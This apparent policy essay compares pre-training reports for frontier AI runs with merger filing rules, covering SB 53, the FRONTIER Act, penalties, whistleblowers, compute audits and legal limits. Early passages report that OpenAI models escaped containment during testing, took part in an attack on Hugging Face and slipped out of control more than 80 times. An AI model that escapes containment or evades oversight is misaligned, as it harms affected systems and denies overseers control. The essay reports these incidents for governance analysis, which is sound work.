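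OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even with complete test results, officials would have had to decide what OpenAI had promised before they could say whether it had broken the law.

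The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a different gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California, but the law's definition did not cover the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty applies when someone dies or is injured or when the harm is catastrophic, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, after Hugging Face had announced a breach. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly reported models escaping containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

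State investigators soon learned more than any report had revealed. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it in November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. The case relies on California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it may not settle what SB 53 requires.

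### Changes to published frameworks

Published safety frameworks can also mislead readers when they change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each important change, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn about it from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

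| Developer's account of the change | Share of important changes |
|---|---|
| Identifies the change and its direction | 36% |
| Mentions the subject, but not what changed | 34% |
| Does not identify the change | 30% |

About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. If developers were simply forgetting to mention small edits, the two rates should be about equal. But the difference does not prove that anyone meant to hide a weaker commitment.

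A Claude model from Anthropic, one of the developers studied, did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually and ran several further checks, but no second person coded the documents independently. Many of the changes predate SB 53, so they did not violate it. The law now requires a large developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change. A company could comply by giving a general reason for the new version without listing the promises it removed. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison for each recent revision of its main safety policy, which shows that a more complete account is practical.

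Outsiders know much less about the private reports. California does not publish individual incident reports or the regular summaries of risks from internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what developers should say about models they use internally, so a very thin summary might satisfy the law. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice send their model reports to the AI Office, which does not publish them either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged it too early to assess in detail how the EU and California rules were affecting companies' behavior.

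### Existing papers and a signature

A pre-training report should rely mainly on documents the developer needs anyway. These would include the memo asking executives to approve the run, the chip reservation, the latest security review and the safety team's comments. The law could also require the developer to hand over any written objections from its staff, which a polished summary would probably leave out.

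Executives would learn that officials read these papers, and some would write less or move sensitive discussions to phone calls. Papers are most reliable when people other than the regulator also rely on them. A developer that understates its planned compute to the regulator must still reserve enough chips from its supplier and explain the bill to its investors. The law should also require developers to keep earlier versions of their papers, so that investigators can compare them as they did in the KKR case.

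A signed certification makes one person responsible for checking that the report is complete. On an American merger form, an officer or similar person certifies under penalty of perjury that the filing is true, correct and complete. In 1999 the investment firm Blackstone paid $2.785 million for leaving out an item 4(c) document. The partner who certified the filing had written the missing document himself, and he paid another $50,000. KKR's alleged omissions show that a signature alone is not enough, especially if the signer relies on outside lawyers to collect the papers.

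An AI executive can certify how many chips the company has reserved but cannot honestly certify what an untrained model will be able to do. For forecasts, the executive should certify that the report includes the one the company used to approve the run and any competing ones its managers received. The developer would then be responsible for reporting its expectations accurately, even if they proved wrong.

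### Penalties

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The table applies the maximum penalties under SB 53, the HSR Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act to a hypothetical violation in which a developer hides the $288 million run from the earlier example for its full 60 days. Neither AI law requires a report on an individual run, so the table compares only the size of the penalties.

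| Penalty | Maximum for 60 days | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|
| HSR Act, $53,088 a day | $3.2 million | 1.1% |
| SB 53, $1 million for one violation | $1 million | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, $10,000 a day without a statement | $600,000 | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $600 million | 208% |

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. If q is the chance that officials discover the violation, F is the fine and B is what the company gains by hiding the run, the fine outweighs the gain only when

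q × F > B

If hiding the run avoids leaving chips idle for ten days, which saves $48 million, and officials discover one hidden run in five, the fine would have to exceed $240 million to make hiding unprofitable on average. That is close to the total penalty KKR has agreed to pay over 16 deals. The first three penalties in the table are all far smaller.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue also applies to supplying incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A well-funded startup may have little revenue, so an American law could instead set the maximum at the cost of the training run or a share of revenue, whichever is higher. Honest mistakes that a developer corrects quickly should carry much smaller fines. Otherwise, lawyers will advise developers to delay every report until they have checked each sentence.

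### Employees who come forward

A large training run involves many engineers, so a developer would have trouble hiding one from its own staff. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, but its protection from retaliation mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips might be the first to notice an unreported run and still not be covered. A reporting law should protect anyone who works on a run, including contractors.

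Legal protection may not be enough to persuade employees who own shares in the company to report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At 10%, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would yield a reward of only $100,000, while an employee's shares could be worth millions. Rewards would therefore work better alongside larger penalties. Rewards could also attract weak or malicious accusations, so officials would still need records to check the claims.

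### Checking the compute

Cloud companies already keep some of the records officials would need. Their billing systems log which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Ansari compares 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute and considers the use of these billing records workable now.

Officials could look for hidden runs in much the same way as Barrios and Wollmann looked for hidden mergers, by subtracting what a company had declared from its total. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 9 million chip-days. With the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, one chip-day provides about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which accounts for 2.6 million chip-days, and its records show another 3 million spent serving customers. That leaves

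9 − 2.6 − 3 = 3.4 million chip-days

or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a second run above the American threshold. The developer may have used those chips for hundreds of small experiments, or left many of them idle. The calculation does not prove that it hid a run, but it gives officials a specific question to ask and a reason to see the records of what the chips were doing.

This check is weaker when a developer owns its data centers or divides its work among several cloud companies, because no single supplier then has the full record. The law could require each large data center to report its total chip use, and officials could compare the figures with chip sales and electricity bills. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide from its power company. If each chip used one kilowatt, including cooling, the cluster would consume 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about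 3,600 a day for training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022.

A regulator can tell from electricity use that a large computer is running, but not whether it is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But the settings were cooperative, and Ansari found no systematic test of how well the method works when a developer tries to disguise a run.

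Secure meters built into the chips would provide stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. Someone with access to the chip's basic software might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A reporting law passed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on bills, power records and inspections until at least the early 2030s.

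## In what ways is a training run unlike a merger?

Merger officials apply a legal test much older than the duty to file, but there is no settled test for which training runs are unacceptable. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison. A training run is also harder to predict than a merger and easier to hide or move abroad, and a report about it contains secrets that may stay valuable for longer. These differences don't rule out a duty to report, but they make it harder to justify stopping a run, and an American court would expect a justification.

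### No Section 7 for training runs

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". When Congress added the filing requirement in 1976, courts had been interpreting the law for six decades. In 1963, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of the Philadelphia market, and treated a share that large as a threat to competition in itself. Officials reading the first filings therefore knew which facts to look for, and companies could guess how the officials would react.

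Officials reading a pre-training report would have no such guide. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage, but does not specify the features of a planned run that make one likely. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found no agreed way to measure a model's catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, contrast this with medicine, where regulators know that many drugs can harm the liver and can use trials to measure the harm and estimate its probability. Tests for dangerous behavior in AI models are more like bank stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with an imagined crisis. Officials ran stress tests before 2008, but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.

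Section 7 of the Clayton Act was also vague in 1914, and judges clarified it case by case. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to keep most drugs off the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and, in 1962, a requirement to prove that a drug works. Reports on training runs could provide the experience from which a standard develops. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue that the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

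This is a good argument for requiring notice, but a weaker one for letting officials stop runs. Officials would be inventing the rule as they applied it, and developers could not predict the outcome. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing objections only on a few grounds that officials can check in advance. For example, officials might be allowed to object if the developer's security is too weak for the model it expects to produce, or if its previous model crossed a danger threshold and still lacks safeguards.

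### Forecasting a model

Merger officials make forecasts too, but usually about products that already have prices and customers. For several years, AI regulators had a rough substitute for that evidence in scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more compute and data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could use these laws to roughly predict what a run would produce, as long as larger runs were the main source of progress.

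Training compute soon became a less reliable guide to a model's capability. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. Much of o1's improvement came from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's compute threshold. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. An official with only the compute figures would have underestimated both small models.

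The effects of some mergers are nearly as uncertain as those of training runs. Grail had no sales when officials had to judge whether Illumina would use it against other makers of cancer tests. Officials can also correct a bad forecast by repeating the review during training, so they don't have to judge the model on the first report alone.

### One company, no closing date

A merger involves a buyer and a seller, each with its own lawyers, and often lenders and shareholders. The buyer and seller sign a contract and set a closing date. The seller wants to be sure it gets paid, so it has a reason to insist that the buyer obey the filing rules. Customers and rivals often learn of the deal and complain if they expect it to hurt them, as someone did about Illumina's acquisition of Grail.

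A developer can begin a training run without an agreement with anyone outside the company except its suppliers. The people the model might harm don't know it exists. The run may also have no clear end. Developers restart failed runs from earlier checkpoints, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that models might keep learning while customers use them. Training such a model would have no equivalent of a merger's closing date.

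Drug companies also work in private, but they eventually need doctors to prescribe their products and insurers to pay for them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes an unapproved drug hard to sell in secret. An AI developer that uses a model only internally needs neither customers nor insurers.

They reply that frontier runs are too large to hide from the companies that provide the computing power. Billing records and employees can also reveal a run. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the same work, suggests that regulators could also rely on developers to watch one another. Merger officials already use complaints from rivals, and know that some rivals complain about a deal because it would make a competitor stronger. All these sources work best for the largest runs and would help much less with a small run that used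 an unusually dangerous method.

### Moving the run abroad

Two American companies cannot avoid European merger law by signing their contract in Texas, because the European Commission's authority depends mainly on their sales in Europe. A developer, however, can move a training run abroad by sending its data to a cluster in another country and bringing back the finished weights as a file. Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries whose rules are cheaper to follow could attract both laboratories and data centers.

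A short notice period gives developers little reason to move training abroad. In the earlier example, a developer that reported 45 days before its run lost no computing time, while a 30-day wait with every chip idle cost $144 million. To avoid that cost by moving, the developer would have to find another 100,000 chips abroad and the power to run them. The law could also apply to an American company wherever it trained its models. An approval system that could delay a run for a year would make moving much more attractive.

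Strict rules do not always drive companies toward lax countries. European drug regulation was once looser than American, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter.

A merger between two foreign companies with no American customers seldom matters to American competition. But a foreign model could help someone attack American computers even if its developer never sold it in the United States. An American filing duty would do nothing about that risk without agreements between governments.

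### Keeping the plan secret

Merging companies tell officials about prices, strategies and weaknesses that they would not show a rival. The HSR Act protects this information by exempting filings from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The agencies may publish the material only as part of a legal proceeding, although Congress can still obtain it. The agencies normally keep the existence of a filing secret too, but they must announce any decision to end the waiting period early, which reveals the filing.

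A pre-training report would need at least as much protection from public disclosure as a merger filing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the Freedom of Information Act already has an exception for trade secrets. But each time someone requests a document, officials have to decide which passages qualify, so a blanket exemption like the one for merger filings would be safer.

Many secrets in a merger filing lose their value once the deal is public, but a new training method could help a competitor or a foreign government for years. Confidentiality rules prevent publication but not theft, so the best protection is to leave such methods out of the report. Officials can assess a run's size, dates and planned tests without knowing the developer's algorithms. They do need to know about the developer's security, which would also interest a thief, but they could read the security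 documents at the company and take no copies.

ARI's blueprint would keep developers' quarterly filings confidential and publish only combined figures once a year. With so few developers, even those figures could reveal what an individual company filed. If only two companies reported runs, each could subtract its own compute from the total and learn the other's.

### Would a waiting period violate free speech?

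A prior restraint is a government action that prevents speech before it happens. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, so a developer might argue that a rule delaying its training run is one.

The argument depends on whether training is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which give instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which an appeals court declined to treat machine-readable code as speech. That decision does not bind courts nationwide, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

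Mark and Scher expect that a court would allow a licensing system with four safeguards even if it found that the First Amendment applied. A rule modeled on the HSR Act would provide most of those safeguards.

| Safeguard | In a rule modeled on the HSR Act |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for refusal | Missing until Congress writes them |
| A prompt decision | A fixed waiting period, if officials cannot keep extending it |
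| Access to a court | The government must ask a judge to stop the run |
| Burden on the government | The government must persuade that judge |

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors either to license a film or to go to court within a short, fixed time. The HSR Act treats mergers similarly. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act fits this pattern less well, because the developer would have to challenge it. ARI's version fits better, because the order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

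If a judge decided that the government's tests targeted what a model says, the government would have to meet a harder standard and show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to take the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more seriously than the risk of losing control of a model, which some may find too abstract. They wrote in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave the government a concrete example of losing control.

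A duty to report with no waiting period would be easier to defend because it wouldn't stop anyone from training or publishing anything. Developers could still object to being forced to speak, but requiring a confidential, factual report is a milder demand than requiring a public statement about the dangers of their products. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

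### Limits on agencies

Congress would have to create the waiting period itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that this requirement would apply to a licensing system for AI. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

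Even with a clear law, ordinary rulemaking is slow. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can take 90 days to review a significant proposal. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and OMB can take another 90 to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, plus the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to define which modifications count toward a model's compute.

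Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must also get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when OMB's final review is included. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but the agency would probably still need approval, because OMB's rules presume that questions sent to a whole industry reach at least ten. The agency might need new approval whenever a change in training methods made its questions out of date.

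Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of the normal rulemaking process. A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. Congress could write the first reporting form into the statute and let officials update its technical questions quickly, while keeping the normal process for rules that lengthen the waiting period or add grounds for refusal. The Texas ruling against the longer merger form shows why officials should still explain what each question is for.

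Existing statutes could support a reporting requirement but probably not a waiting period. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), an Institute for Law & AI review of the main candidate statutes, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation. The most useful existing power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the apparent basis for President Biden's reporting rule. Agencies have mostly used it for occasional industry surveys, and the Commerce Department's last survey of AI was in 1994.

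Critics said that the Defense Production Act could not support Biden's rule. Bullock and colleagues find the critics' public arguments legally dubious, while Mark and Scher consider the law too risky to depend on. They disagree less than this suggests, because Mark and Scher are mainly concerned with restricting models, while Bullock and colleagues consider a wider range of uses, including collecting information. The Act also needs periodic renewal, and the extension that Congress passed in 2018 ran only until September 2025.

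The FTC has a separate power to study industries, which Bullock and colleagues think it might use to track AI development. Officials could learn from a study how developers plan their training runs, but developers would not have to wait before starting them.

### Approval on the drug model

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator uses the evidence a company produces to decide whether it may continue, which gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would. A drug company also expects most of its future profit to come from new products, so it wants to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers, which depend on a steady supply of new models, might behave the same way.

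If the main concern is safety, requiring approval handles doubtful cases better than a notice-and-wait rule, because the developer has to resolve the doubt. Approval also produces better evidence, but only when there is a model to test. No model exists before training, so approval suits a model's release much better than the start of a run.

Carpenter and Ezell are cautious about using the drug approval model for AI. Customers and other developers can alter a model after approval, which makes it hard to say what the regulator approved. Compulsory tests are also difficult to enforce, even in medicine. In a study they cite of drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research five years after approval. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet, though experience with lighter rules could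 help create them.

One part of the drug system closely resembles a pre-training report. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the agency has put it on hold, which it can do without going to court. The agency can judge the plan partly from laboratory and animal tests. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer are its small trial models and its previous large model, which are less reliable guides when the training method has changed.

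### Registration

Under a registration system, a company must put itself or its models on an official list before it can operate legally. This burdens developers little and causes no delay. It also identifies each model, so officials can tell whether two incident reports concern the same one. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, which suggests that a simple duty can improve a company's behavior.

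In their study, they worry more about volume, evasion and false information. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023, and registering even a small share could overwhelm an agency. They expect companies to redesign products to avoid registration, as Nvidia did when it made a slower chip for China that fell below the limit in American export controls. They also cite a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55% broke federal reporting rules. The penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

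A high compute threshold would solve the volume problem by producing perhaps a few dozen reports a year. Evasion and false information are about as serious under notice and wait as under registration. Registration's main disadvantage is that officials may have no time to act on what they learn, which was also the trouble with the FTC's 1969 merger program. The two systems can easily work together. A developer could register once, and each reported run could receive a number that later incident reports would have to cite.

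### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as businesses and pay less attention to individual models. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare these companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

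Examining the whole company covers several dangers that a report on one training run would miss. A spy might steal an algorithm that the developer has not yet used, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model that has some. Officials could ask how the company kept the two apart.

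A spending threshold is also harder to avoid by rearranging a training run, and it needs revising less often than a compute threshold. But it can miss a new company with one very large project. A developer that spent $288 million on the run in the earlier example, and twice that on staff and experiments, would spend a total of $864 million and remain below the $1 billion threshold. Continuous supervision also takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners at government agencies at more than 60,000 in 2022, though they oversee far more companies than an AI regulator would.

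Lawfare reports that the executive branch has considered a self-regulatory industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that the developers would control the body or that its rules would stifle them.

Company-based regulation handles continuing risks better than a notice-and-wait system does, but it does not by itself ensure that officials learn of a decision before it becomes expensive to change. Examiners who visit every three months could miss a company's approval of a major run between visits. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do, but accept that some duties could concern particular models. One such duty could be to report large runs before they start, with a separate compute threshold for newcomers that spend too little to be covered.
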